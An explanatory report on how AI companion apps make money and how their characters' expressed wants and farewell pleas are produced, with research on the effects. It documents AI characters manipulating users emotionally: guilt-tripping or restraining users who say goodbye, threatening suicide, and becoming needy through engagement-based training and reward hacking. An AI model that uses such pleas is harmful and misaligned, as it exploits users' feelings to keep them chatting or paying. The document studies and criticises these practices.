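# Companion AIs whose expressed wants push users toward spending

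## Companion apps and how they make money

A companion app is sold mainly as an ongoing relationship with an AI character, who may be a friend, a romantic partner or a mentor. The user chooses or designs the character and talks with it by text, voice or video, and a language model generates what it says. The app is usually free to start, and the company makes money later from subscriptions, virtual goods and advertising. Some of the selling happens while the user is with a character that says it cares about them.

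Replika, one of the older apps, shows its character as an animated figure in a room that the user can furnish. In November 2025, researchers led from Trinity College Dublin tested Replika and four other popular apps, following a fixed script and making purchases. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) reports that the figure stood in the background of Replika's subscription screens and expressed pleasure when the user bought something for it. Because the figure expressed this pleasure after the payment, the link between feeling and sale is less clear than if it had first said it longed for a new coat and the tester had then bought the coat.

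An expressed want is a character's statement or display that it desires, hopes for, misses or is hurt by something. The term does not imply that the character feels anything. Monetized emotional pressure is the use of a character's expressed wants or feelings to make a user more likely to pay or keep paying. Both terms overlap with "dark pattern", an older term from research on web shops and games for an interface that alters a user's choices or information to benefit the designer at the user's expense, whether or not anyone intended it. A large "subscribe" button beside a tiny X is a dark pattern that doesn't use emotion. A character that says it is looking forward to tomorrow's chat expresses a want unconnected to spending, and many users came for exactly that. The boundaries between these categories are not sharp, and the Dublin team's own annotators disagreed about whether a character's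 message of thanks after a purchase counts as a dark pattern.

Emotional pressure in these apps is monetized only when a character's expressed feeling is tied to a payment. A character that expresses worry because the user has been away is appealing for more chat, and the user can reply for free. Other sales devices don't involve the character's feelings at all. HiWaifu, an app built around anime characters, plays a full-screen video ad each time the user opens a chat, which is irritating and perhaps a dark pattern, but the character has no part in it.

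Pleas not to cancel are hard to classify as pushes toward spending. When the Dublin testers told each character that they were about to unsubscribe and delete the app, Nomi's replied, in part, "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply." The character didn't mention money, but a user who gives in may well keep paying. Pleas to keep talking are also hard to classify in apps that show ads, because every extra chat brings in a little revenue even if the user never spends anything.

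### How large the market is

Published figures for the market differ by a factor of a thousand. *Cruel Companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) quotes a consultancy's forecast of about $140.75 billion by 2030. Estimates of what people have spent in the apps are in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

The best-known figures come from Appfigures, which estimates app-store sales. It found 337 active companion apps with revenue in mid-2025, 128 of them new that year, according to Appetizer Mobile's *AI companion apps bring in 120M in 2025* (2025), which relays TechCrunch's report of the data. Rauh and colleagues give 16 active apps for 2022 and 86 for 2024. Appfigures put revenue at $82 million for the first half of 2025 and expected more than $120 million for the full year. That projection looks cautious, since doubling the first-half revenue gives $164 million.

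Most of the apps earn very little. Gadget Review's *AI Companion Apps Hit $120M as Digital Relationships Go Mainstream* (2025) cites Appfigures data showing 60 million downloads in the half-year, revenue of $1.18 per download, and 89% of revenue going to the top 10% of apps. On those figures, some 34 apps shared about $73 million, while the other 300 or so averaged roughly $30,000 each over the six months.

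Newer estimates are much higher. Sensor Tower's *State of AI Apps in APAC 2026 Report* (2026) puts companion-app revenue at $150 million for the first quarter of 2026, more than Appfigures' $120 million mark for all of 2025. Some of the difference may come from how the two firms count. Appfigures' *AI Apps Break Revenue Records (And It's Not Just ChatGPT)* explains that, unless otherwise specified, its figures are what developers keep after Apple and Google take their fee, and the two firms may define the category differently. Still, only a large difference in method would explain the whole gap. The number of apps has probably grown as well. Indicator's *AI companion apps are a nonconsensual nightmare* reports almost 500 in the app stores, although that count may include apps that earn nothing.

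Users are harder to count than apps because people also treat general assistants such as ChatGPT as companions. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues, 2025) included such use in a scan of 110 platforms and estimated 1.1 to 2.2 billion visits a month worldwide, based on web data from January to March 2025. The range is wide because the share of general-assistant use that resembles companionship could be anywhere from 3.4% to 39.8%, and those assistants account for between a third and six-sevenths of the visits.

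Qian and colleagues found that romantic and sexual companion sites drew about 29 million unique visitors a month, against 13 million for mixed-use platforms, which combine purposes such as friendship, flirtation and practical help. But visitors to the mixed-use platforms came back 16 times a month on average, compared with only 3 times for the romantic and sexual sites. Their scan relied on browser traffic and covered mobile apps thinly. They found revenue figures for only 4.2% of the romantic and sexual companion companies, which is about two firms.

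### What users pay for

Companion apps make money in several ways at once. A subscription typically unlocks unlimited messages, better memory, images, voice or explicit content. Users can also buy in-app currency, such as coins or gems, with real money or earn it in the app, then spend it on smaller things such as clothes for the character or extra generated pictures. All five apps in the Dublin study had such a currency. Advertising brings in money from users who pay nothing.

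Company filings confirm this mix of revenue sources, though they seldom report the companion product separately. In its Hong Kong prospectus, MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the companion app Talkie and its sister app Xingye, lists premium subscriptions, token-based purchases and online marketing as its sources of consumer revenue. It reports an average of 27.6 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025, and about 1.77 million paying users. The second figure is 6.4% of the first, but this is a poor estimate of the share of Talkie users who pay, because both figures include users of MiniMax's video and audio tools. The paying total also counts everyone who paid at any point in the nine months, which will exceed the number paying in a typical month.

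Indicator cites a Sensor Tower estimate that Linky, a heavily gamified app with more than 10 million downloads on Google's store, had $700,000 in in-app purchases in a single month. Such estimates track payments through the Apple and Google stores and leave out advertising revenue, which can be substantial. Character.AI, a large platform for chatting with user-made characters, had $5.3 million in revenue in August 2026, with $2.5 million from advertising and $2.8 million from subscriptions.

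Prices are difficult to compare, partly because the apps obscure them. Rauh and colleagues found that Replika and Nomi did not make clear what a subscription unlocks, and that several apps made paid features look available until the user tried to use them. Pricing in coins also hides the cost in money and tends to leave users with a balance too small to spend, which gives them a reason to buy more. Some prices are strange, such as those in Paradot, where white skin tones for a character cost more than any others.

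### What one more month is worth

The commercial interest in a character's feelings comes down to simple arithmetic:

revenue per new user = conversion × monthly price × months kept

Conversion is the share of free users who make a payment. Suppose, as an invented example, that 3% of new users subscribe, pay $20 a month, and stay for 7 months. Each new user, paying or not, then brings in an average of 0.03 × $20 × 7 = $4.20. If subscribers stay for 8 months, the average rises 14% to $4.80, without new customers or price changes. To get the same gain by recruiting more subscribers, the company would have to raise conversion from 3% to about 3.4%.

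If the same share of subscribers cancels every month, a company can raise the average stay from 7 months to 8 by persuading only one in eight of the people about to cancel to keep subscribing. An average stay of 7 months means that one subscriber in 7 leaves each month, or 14.3%, while an average of 8 months means one in 8, or 12.5%. Only an experiment can show whether a sad message at the moment of cancellation has that much effect, but the small change required explains why a company would want to find out.

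If anything, the invented numbers are too high. Appfigures' $1.18 per download is a cruder measure than revenue per new user, but it is well below $4.20. The formula also treats all paying users alike, though their spending on gifts and currency may differ.

A companion app has to run a language model for every reply, so its computing bill rises with each conversation, as PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) points out. A social network, by contrast, can serve another hour of scrolling for almost nothing. If a free user talks to a companion app for two hours a day, the company can recover the expense by showing that user advertisements or by persuading them to pay.

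### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI never turned its users' attention into much revenue. It is at the edge of the companion category because many of its users come for role-play and entertainment. Investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023. Liu (2026), in *一家AI明星公司申请破产*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Google paid about $2.7 billion in 2024 to license the company's technology and rehire its founders. Liu also cites figures from a later chief executive, Karandeep Anand. The platform had more than 20 million monthly users, who spent an average of 75 minutes a day on it, but its annualized revenue was only a little over $30 million, or about $1.50 per user. Anand conceded that the company had not made revenue a priority before 2025.

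Character.ai launched in-app advertising in mid-2025 and spent more on marketing its subscriptions. It filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and its new chief executive, Colin Adams, gave the court a sworn account of its finances. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) reports from that document that monthly advertising revenue had grown fivefold in 13 months and subscription revenue had more than quadrupled since January 2024. About 12 million people used the platform each month, for an average of 120 minutes a day. The company was still making an operating loss of $8–9 million a month.

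August's revenue comes to about 44 cents per monthly user. Revenue and loss imply costs of $13–14 million, or more than a dollar per user. Rijo reports that computing took 45% of costs; if that share held in August, computing alone cost about $6 million, more than the company's total revenue. Extra conversation helps a business in that position only if it leads to a subscription or brings in enough advertising revenue to cover its own cost.

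Character.AI had other troubles, so its failure is weak evidence about companion apps in general. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Families and states had sued it over harm to children, and from October 2025 it restricted and then ended open-ended chat for users under 18, who had been a conspicuous part of its audience. Rijo notes that it is unclear from the court filing whether the figures for users and minutes date from before or after that change. Still, in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, Koebler (2026) concludes from the filings that the business was unsustainable even without the legal bills, and the monthly accounts support that conclusion.

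On December 2, 2026, Character.ai named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for its brand, apps and AI models, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The bid was worth over $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. Disney separately bid $20 million for a non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. The price of the platform equals about six months of revenue at August's rate. The new owner intends to keep the service running and to preserve adult users' characters and chat histories, but will not receive the accounts of users under 18. A hearing on the sale is set for December 7 and 8, and the company expects to close the sale around the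 end of the month.

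## How a character comes to express wants

A language model writes a reply by predicting, piece by piece, what text is likely to come next. When a companion character writes that it missed the user, the line may come from a sentence someone at the company typed, from instructions about the character's personality, from the human writing the model learned from, or from training that favoured replies that keep people chatting. The app may also store information about the user and control when the character writes first. These sources overlap, and a user who reads "I missed you" cannot tell which one produced it.

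### Lines and instructions that people write

A company can write the character's want itself. Every user who hasn't opened the app for a day might get the same notification, "Your companion misses you". Even researchers who record an app screen by screen can't always tell fixed text from generated text. Rauh and colleagues noted 171 human-like features in five apps and could not tell whether 20 of them came from the interface or the model.

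A company can also give the model instructions and let it write the character's lines. The app sends these instructions in a hidden text, called a system prompt, that describes the character and how it should behave. The best-known example is Ani, an anime girlfriend that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025 to paying subscribers of its chatbot Grok. Know Your Meme's *Grok Ani AI Companion* records that on July 14, the day Musk announced the feature, an X user posted what they claimed were Ani's instructions. The posted text, *xAI Ani System Prompt*, contains the lines "You are the user's CRAZY IN LOVE girlfriend" and "You are EXTREMELY JEALOUS", and describes the relationship as codependent. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* separately reported that Grok's own website exposed the prompts behind its characters, including Ani's, so the leak is probably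 genuine.

A model with a role like that can express wants that nobody wrote down. When a Tom's Guide reporter returned to the Grok app after a break, Ani's greeting included "Time moves so slowly when you're not here" (*I tried Grok’s new companion feature*).

Users write personas too. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had dated an AI companion as young adults, 13 of whom also shared chat excerpts. One woman had chosen a character on Character.AI that another user had based on a mentally ill figure from a book she didn't know. It seemed gentlemanly at first, but later it objected to the dress she planned to wear to a party, and it threatened suicide when she tried to break up. Although a user wrote the persona, the platform hosted it and supplied the model. Platforms also decide which personas to promote. Linky, for example, has a category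 called "Yandere", an anime term for a lover who becomes obsessive or violent.

### Imitation

Novels, scripts and online conversations are full of people who pine for each other, so a model trained on them can produce pining dialogue without being instructed to. Some developers want more of this dialogue. Chai Research, which makes the companion app Chai, trained its chatbot further on novels because ordinary conversation data had made its replies bland.

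General-purpose assistants sometimes produce needy lines as well. One man in Chen and Hiniker's study told his ChatGPT companion that he was tired of studying. It replied that it wondered whether, once his life got better, "you'll stop talking to me altogether". His earlier messages may explain that line, since he was treating the chatbot as a girlfriend and models tend to continue in the style of the conversation. A companion app's persona can't explain it, because OpenAI doesn't sell ChatGPT mainly as a companion.

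In *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), engineers at Meta removed all emojis from a model's replies before scoring them, so that training could not reward emojis directly. The average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, which the team attributed to the model copying and amplifying the style of earlier messages. If the model does the same with sadness, one insecure line makes the next more likely, but nobody seems to have tested this.

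### Training on engagement

A company can also train its characters on what users do. The basic method has four steps:

1. Collect conversations from the live app.
2. Label each reply by what the user did next, such as writing back or returning the following day.
3. Train a second model, called a reward model, to predict that label from the reply and the conversation before it.
4. Have the chatbot draft several replies and send the one with the highest score, or retrain the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more common.

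The classic public account comes from Chai Research. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, used labels that cost nothing to collect. In the simplest version, a reply got a 1 if the user sent at least a set number of further messages, and a 0 otherwise. Other labels recorded whether the user had asked for a different reply or how many stars the user had given. The reward model then estimated:

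score of a reply = probability that its label is 1, given the conversation so far

The chatbot drafted four replies each time, and the user saw only the one that a reward model scored highest. The team compared three reward models against a version of the same chatbot without one, giving each version its own group of new users for 30 days.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
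|---|---|---|
| User keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10 in 100 new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, the best version would raise that to about 13. The label that lengthened conversations most was the least effective at bringing people back, so a company that wants subscribers to stay for months has a reason to care about more than conversation length. The paper also reports gains in conversation length of up to 70%. It went online unfinished, with an "X" in place of several numbers, but the retention results are complete, with error margins of about 4.5 percentage points.

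Irvine and colleagues measured what users did but did not report whether the winning replies were needier. A hypothetical example shows how replies could become needier. A user writes that it is time for bed, and the chatbot drafts four replies. The reward model has learned from past conversations how often users kept chatting after similar replies.

| Drafted reply | Predicted chance that the user keeps chatting |
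|---|---|
| "Good night, sleep well." | 0.41 |
| "Good luck with your interview tomorrow." | 0.46 |
| "I saw a blue coat in the shop that I'd love to wear for you." | 0.52 |
| "Already? I get so lonely when you're gone." | 0.63 |

When the character sounded lonely, people wrote back to comfort it, so the reward model learned to score lonely replies higher. Nobody at the company asked for loneliness, and none of the labels refer to it.

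Picking the highest-scoring of several drafts can also make a rare kind of reply common. Suppose the chatbot drafts a lonely reply one time in ten, and such a reply always gets the top score. With four drafts, the chance that at least one is lonely is 1 − 0.9⁴, so users see a lonely reply 34% of the time instead of 10%. With sixteen drafts, which Irvine and colleagues also tried, the figure is 81%. Retraining the chatbot on its winning replies compounds the effect. If retraining raises the share of lonely drafts to 34%, picking the best of four raises the share users see to 81%.

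*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained versions of its general assistant partly on the heart reactions users can leave on a reply. The version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them, with the largest gains in uses such as role-play, relationship support and companionship. It also began to overuse phrases like "bye, sending love!", and the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so the reward model had learned to score farewells highly.

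Engineers call this reward hacking, which means the model raises its score in a way its makers didn't intend. *Echo-N1* (2025), a paper on training AI companions, warns that reward models that give a single score are especially prone to it. In Meta's documented case, training produced affectionate wording that nobody requested. But the model used that wording to say goodbye too readily, and it also asked about half as many follow-up questions. A label based on whether users kept chatting would instead push a model to prolong the conversation.

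The system that Nie and colleagues describe is closer to a companion app. It runs the user-made characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and the team built 15 versions of it with the stated goal of raising engagement. In week-long tests, seven of the eight versions released after the public launch did better than the version before them. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much they used them when they did.

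Meta relied mainly on paid annotators, who compared replies and chose the more engaging one. It also trained models to predict whether a user would write back within ten minutes or leave a thumbs-up, but used those predictions only to help choose training examples. The team judged them too easy to game for direct training, partly because users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where flattery is common. Optimizing too hard for the reward model's score backfired in one version. On user conversations, its replies scored higher than those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, yet users who chatted with it did so 2.9% less.

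A chatbot can be trained on return visits without ignoring the user's welfare. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a method for the mental-health chatbot Ash. One model predicts from a finished conversation whether the user will return, while other signals related to the user's welfare limit how the chatbot may raise the predicted chance of return. The design at least allows for the possibility that people come back for bad reasons, though how well it works depends on the welfare signals.

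### If the training signal were payment

To train on purchases, the company would only have to change the label, so that a reply got a 1 if the user bought something within, say, an hour. Suppose, in the earlier example of four bedtime replies, that users buy something after 0.2% of plain good nights, 0.3% of lonely replies and 1.1% of replies about the blue coat. The reply about the coat would now score highest. The lonely reply keeps a free user chatting but may earn the company nothing. Over many rounds, the character would express less desire for time with the user and more for things the shop sells.

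The users who shape the character would also change. Those who never pay would supply no positive examples, so the character could learn how to talk to everyone from a small group of heavy spenders.

A company could train a model on purchases even though they are rare. Users leave a heart on only about 0.1% of the assistant's messages, but Han and colleagues trained on hearts by raising the share of messages with hearts in the data to 10%. Delay is a bigger problem because it is hard to know which of several hundred replies led someone to subscribe a week later.

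No company is publicly known to use payments as a signal for training a character's replies. Chai's published labels cover continued chat, requests for a different reply and star ratings. Meta lists continued chat, emoji reactions and written feedback as signals for its characters. This is weak evidence that no company trains on payments, since companies publish little about how they shape their characters. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes character training as largely unexplored in the public literature as of mid-2026.

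Even without a payment label, a company can produce a character that pushes users toward spending. It can test two versions of a character and keep the one that earns more, or limit free messages so that users have to pay for longer conversations. One woman told Chen and Hiniker that her AI boyfriend would angrily block her during arguments, and that trying to win him back quickly used up her free messages. A character trained only to prolong conversations could produce that result.

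### Memory, notifications and diaries

Companion apps store facts about the user and add them to what the model receives with each new message. In Chen and Hiniker's interviews, people often took this as a sign of care. One was touched when her companion brought up a small detail she had mentioned days earlier.

Memory could also make a character's expressed wants more persuasive. If the stored conversation includes the user comforting the character the last time it sounded insecure, the model could follow that example and sound insecure again. The interviews don't show that any app records which appeals work on which user, but interviews would be unlikely to reveal this.

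A user's guilt can distort the training data as well. In *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, Hiniker, Chen and colleagues quote a user whose companion would suddenly say "Don't abandon me". She disliked how often it did this. Sometimes she comforted it, and sometimes she pressed the button for a different reply, which made her feel bad, as if she had erased what it said. Under Chai's labels, pressing the button would count against the plea and comforting the character would count in its favour. A plea that makes people feel too guilty to reject it would therefore look like a good reply.

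A model generates nothing until other software calls it, so a character can write first only if a developer has built a schedule or a trigger. While one woman in Chen and Hiniker's study was visiting her boyfriend's city, her AI companion sent notifications to her phone, including "why are you with a person and not me right now?" The jealousy may have come from the persona and the detail about her being with someone from memory, but the app's software initiated the messages. Rauh and colleagues received dozens of notifications a day from Linky, most of them suggestive, and found at least four settings on two screens for turning them off. It was often unclear whether the notifications were supposed to be from a person or an AI character.

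Some apps use diaries to suggest that the character has a life while the user is away. Replika's diary describes what the character "did" and "thought" during that time, and some entries seem to steer the user towards certain topics or more personal disclosures. On Nika AI, the character writes a journal entry about its feelings once a conversation passes fifty exchanges. Somebody chose that threshold, even if the model writes the whole entry.

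### Design or accident

Companies can say that needy lines are by-products of a model that nobody fully controls. Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) partly agree. In *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US nonprofit, they write that manipulative patterns can emerge without any intent to deceive and can persist even when a company tries to remove them. But they also argue that the differences between platforms point to design choices. Hiniker and colleagues go further and argue that developers should never optimize for engagement or attachment, because doing so would reward clinginess whether or not anyone planned it.

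When the Dublin testers said they were leaving, Nomi's character pleaded with them, while HiWaifu's walked away. This difference is weaker evidence of a deliberate choice than it seems, because the two apps may run on different models. The choice of training signal is better evidence, since a person has to make it. But people can choose to reward continued chat without intending to make the character needy, and its first needy lines may well surprise them.

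That excuse gets weaker with time. Meta's engineers noticed the overuse of goodbyes, emojis and "OMG", and they cut repetitive phrases by 60% in live conversations. A company that looks for a verbal habit can often reduce it. Nie and colleagues' list of the main traits monitored includes emojis, preachiness and needless refusals, but not neediness or guilt. A company that never measures pleading can truthfully say it didn't know how much its characters plead, but it chose not to measure it.

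The best evidence of intent is in companies' internal persona prompts, notification templates, training labels and instructions to annotators. Records of experiments would be especially useful, because they could show that a company tested a less clingy character, saw retention fall and deliberately went back to the clingy one.

Outsiders have less evidence. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) uses real conversations with Character.AI, Replika and GPT-4.1 to infer which goals would best explain each chatbot's replies to vulnerable users. This allows a fair comparison between platforms, but a chatbot can behave as if it had a goal that nobody gave it. The timing of pleas may reveal more, because a language model has no information about a user's remaining free messages or renewal date unless a developer supplies it. If pleas cluster just before a limit or renewal across many accounts, and don't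 appear at similar points in conversations without one, the timing is hard to explain as an accident.

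## Why people respond when a character is sad

People can know that a character is software and still feel bad about leaving it. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analyzed 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions that a classifier had judged likely to come from teenagers. They found that knowing the AI was artificial did not prevent guilt, a sense of obligation or grief. Their search favored posts about attachment and distress, so the sample can't show how common these feelings are. But the finding suggests that reminding users the character isn't real may do little for those who already know.

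If people keep talking to a sad character out of politeness, its plea should work on someone who met it minutes ago, whereas if they stay out of attachment to the character or concern for it, the same plea should work better after months together.

### Politeness, attachment and care

Politeness is the simplest explanation. Namvarpour and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people apply social rules to computers they know aren't human. One rule is that it's rude to walk away while someone is talking to you, especially if they have just asked a question. A user who follows that rule will answer a clingy character even if they feel nothing for it.

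Attachment takes longer to form. The Harvard Business School working paper *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, May 2026) applies attachment theory, which psychologists first developed to explain the bond between infants and their caregivers. According to the theory, people stay close to an attachment figure, suffer when they lose it, turn to it for comfort and draw confidence from it. De Freitas finds signs of all four in users of companion apps, though the evidence that users draw confidence from their companions is thin.

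The more original part of the paper concerns people's urge to comfort someone who seems distressed or vulnerable. An AI companion can tell its user at any hour that it is lonely and needs him in particular, which a singer can't do with each fan. De Freitas calls the result "caregiving-system capture". A user who leaves a distressed character gives up a source of comfort and also abandons someone who appears to need help.

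Sixth Tone reported a case that fits this account. OpenAI retired GPT-4o, the model behind many people's ChatGPT companions, in February 2026. In a funeral video for the model, one user said she had wanted to cancel her subscription once it was gone, but GPT-4o had asked her to think of its successor as "our child". This is only one anecdote, but the request gave her someone to look after, and she had to keep subscribing to do so.

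*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) also analyzes a companion's tendency to make users protective as one of four potentially harmful traits, though it describes its account of causes and effects as speculative.

The caregiving theory is largely untested too. De Freitas makes two predictions that the paper does not test. If researchers strengthen a user's attachment, for instance by having the character share more about itself, the character's distress should keep the user there more effectively. Feelings of responsibility for the AI should also help explain why some users withdraw from other people, even after researchers account for the comfort those users get from it.

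Curiosity and anger could also prolong a conversation. A character that hints at a secret makes people curious, and one that forbids them to leave may provoke an angry reply, which still extends the chat.

### Goodbyes in six apps

The most detailed evidence on these explanations comes from research on farewell appeals, which are emotional messages a character sends when a user says goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) counted these messages in popular apps and then tested their effects in experiments.

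They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots by searching old conversations for 60 phrases such as "gtg" and "ttyl". They found at least one in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, a chatbot dating from 2008. The rate was 11.5% in 20,810 conversations on Flourish, a wellness app, and 11.8% in 2,198 conversations from an earlier experiment on loneliness. In very long conversations it could exceed 50%. The team concludes that more engaged users are more likely to say goodbye, though a long conversation also gives a matching phrase more chances to appear. None of these conversations came from the large commercial companion apps, so nobody outside those companies knows how many of their users say goodbye and give the character a chance to make a farewell appeal.

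The team then said goodbye 200 times on each of six apps. No ordinary users took part, although the paper's abstract calls these "real farewells". GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the team sent a line such as "It's time for me to head out", and two researchers classified the character's reply. They found manipulative replies to 59% of goodbyes on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI, 13.5% on Chai and none on Flourish.

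The counts above add up to 374 manipulative replies out of 1,000 (37.4%) on the five apps other than Flourish, or 31.2% with Flourish included. The abstract of an earlier version gave 43%, which these counts don't support. The latest version changes this to 37%, but its closing discussion still refers to "nearly half" of replies.

The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics.

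| Tactic | What the character does | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving will hurt it | 21.1% |
| Pressure to respond | Asks questions that press the user to answer | 19.8% |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something the user will miss | 15.5% |
| Restraint | Acts as if the user can't leave without its permission | 13.4% |
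| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user hadn't said it | 3.2% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic. "Emotional neglect" is the category closest to a plain expressed want and accounts for about 79 replies, or roughly 8% of the goodbyes on the five apps. Characters that say they will suffer are therefore less common than the headline figure suggests.

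The differences between apps are hard to interpret. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and a character who grabs the user's wrist may be playing a role that its creator wrote and its fans enjoy. Replika offers a single companion, so its 31% is better evidence about the company's own product.

Flourish's score of zero shows that a companion can let users leave. The company is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that commits it to a social purpose, and it sold no premium extras at the time. The team suggests that Flourish's focus on wellness explains the result. That is plausible, but Flourish differs from the other apps in so many ways that one comparison can't isolate the cause.

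### An experiment with strangers

De Freitas and colleagues built a companion AI, Jessie, on GPT-4 to test whether farewell appeals keep people talking. They recruited 1,178 people online and kept 1,161 after comprehension checks. Each participant chatted with Jessie for 15 minutes and was then told to send one of three short goodbyes. Jessie gave one of six scripted replies, chosen at random. Participants could then end the conversation or continue for up to ten more minutes.

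The table below gives the average result for each reply. The last column comes from a separate experiment in which 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated on a 100-point scale how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Tactic | Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | "Goodbye and take care. I hope you have a calm and peaceful day" | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
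| Fear of missing out | "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint | Grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going." | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | Complains of getting no answer: "You're just going to leave?" | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Premature exit | Asks why the user is going so soon: "We were just starting to get to know each other!" | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
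| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral goodbye, and each difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the plea that expresses the strongest want, "I exist solely for you", had the smallest effect. It kept people 26 seconds longer than the neutral goodbye, while the curiosity hook, which promises one more thing, kept them 82 seconds longer. The curiosity hook also contains a want, since Jessie "wants" to say something, but it tempts the user with information.

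The claim that farewell appeals increase engagement 14 times comes from this one hook. People who received it sent 3.60 messages on average, against 0.23 in the neutral group. That is almost 16 times as many, or an increase of more than 14 times the neutral figure, which is where the paper's number comes from. Calculated the same way, the hook increased words sixfold and time fivefold. Harvard's own news site, in *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025), reported that engagement after a goodbye sometimes rose up to 14-fold, without saying that the figure applies only to messages. The ratio is so large partly because at least three in four people in the neutral group sent nothing more. People who received "I exist solely for you" sent about four times as many messages as the neutral group.

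The neutral reply may make the tactics look stronger than they are. "Goodbye and take care" closes the conversation, while most of the other replies leave it open. The team didn't test a friendly question about the user's evening, which might also have kept people for a minute. It is therefore unclear how much of the effect comes from emotional pressure and how much from not ending the conversation.

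The farewell experiments can't show that a sad character makes people spend money, because they measured only time, messages and words. Jessie had nothing to sell, and participants were paid for their time.

### Curiosity, anger and good manners

After the chat, participants rated how curious, angry, guilty or pleased they had felt when Jessie's reply arrived. The researchers then used a mediation analysis to test whether a reply changed a feeling and whether people who felt it more strongly stayed longer.

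Curiosity explained part of the hook's effect on time, messages and words. Anger explained part of every tactic's effect on messages and words, but not on time, which fits people sending a quick retort and leaving. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of these effects. With "I exist solely for you", curiosity worked in the opposite direction. The researchers suspect that the neediness put people off and made some of them leave sooner.

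This kind of analysis is weaker evidence than the experiment itself, because the researchers could randomly assign the replies but not the feelings, which people reported only after deciding when to leave. The absence of guilt is also unsurprising because people had known Jessie for only fifteen minutes. De Freitas and colleagues had doubted in advance that this was long enough to produce much guilt.

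The questionnaire didn't ask about politeness, but many participants were polite in their conversations. Two of the authors read 250 conversations in which the participant had kept writing after one of the five tactics. They judged 42.8% of these participants to be polite, 30.5% curious and 14.8% hostile, with some people in more than one group. Among those who were told "I exist solely for you", 54.2% were polite and only 2.1% curious. One participant reassured the pleading chatbot with "You have been more than enough". Another wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Three-quarters of all these participants repeated that they were leaving, which means that much of the extra engagement came from people trying to end the conversation.

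These results fit the caregiving theory poorly. The reply that showed the most need was the least effective, and guilt, which we would expect if people felt responsible for Jessie, played no detectable part. Many of the kind replies could have been politeness. De Freitas's later paper nonetheless cites the farewell experiments as direct evidence that companies exploit the urge to care. The theory may still be right about people who have talked to the same character for a year, but a 15-minute conversation can't test that.

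A follow-up experiment with 1,160 people varied the length of the acquaintance, but only from 5 minutes to 15. The curiosity hook worked equally well at both lengths, raising curiosity by 15 to 18 points on a 100-point scale and leaving enjoyment unchanged. The team didn't repeat the test with the needy plea, which a longer relationship would be most likely to strengthen.

### How neediness can cost a company customers

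In the experiment on intention to quit, people imagined using a fictional companion app, read a two-line exchange and rated their reactions. The message "I exist solely for you" raised the intention to quit from 46 to 70 and the intention to speak badly of the app from 35 to 62. Participants also held the company more liable and were more inclined to say it deserved to be sued, though agreement with that was still low, at 31 out of 100. Only the message in which the companion grabbed the user's arm provoked a stronger reaction overall.

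The curiosity hook caused no measurable backlash. The researchers suggest that people don't notice it, but participants rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. Participants seem to have noticed the manipulation and not minded much. For a company, the hook is the better tool on both counts.

Real users might be more or less forgiving of a needy character than the participants, who had no history with it and no subscription to cancel. What people say they would do is also a poor guide to what they do. Still, some unprompted reactions were consistent with the participants' answers. After the earlier experiment, people who had talked to Jessie called the chatbot "clingy" and "possessive" on Reddit, and one compared it to an ex-girlfriend who had threatened suicide.

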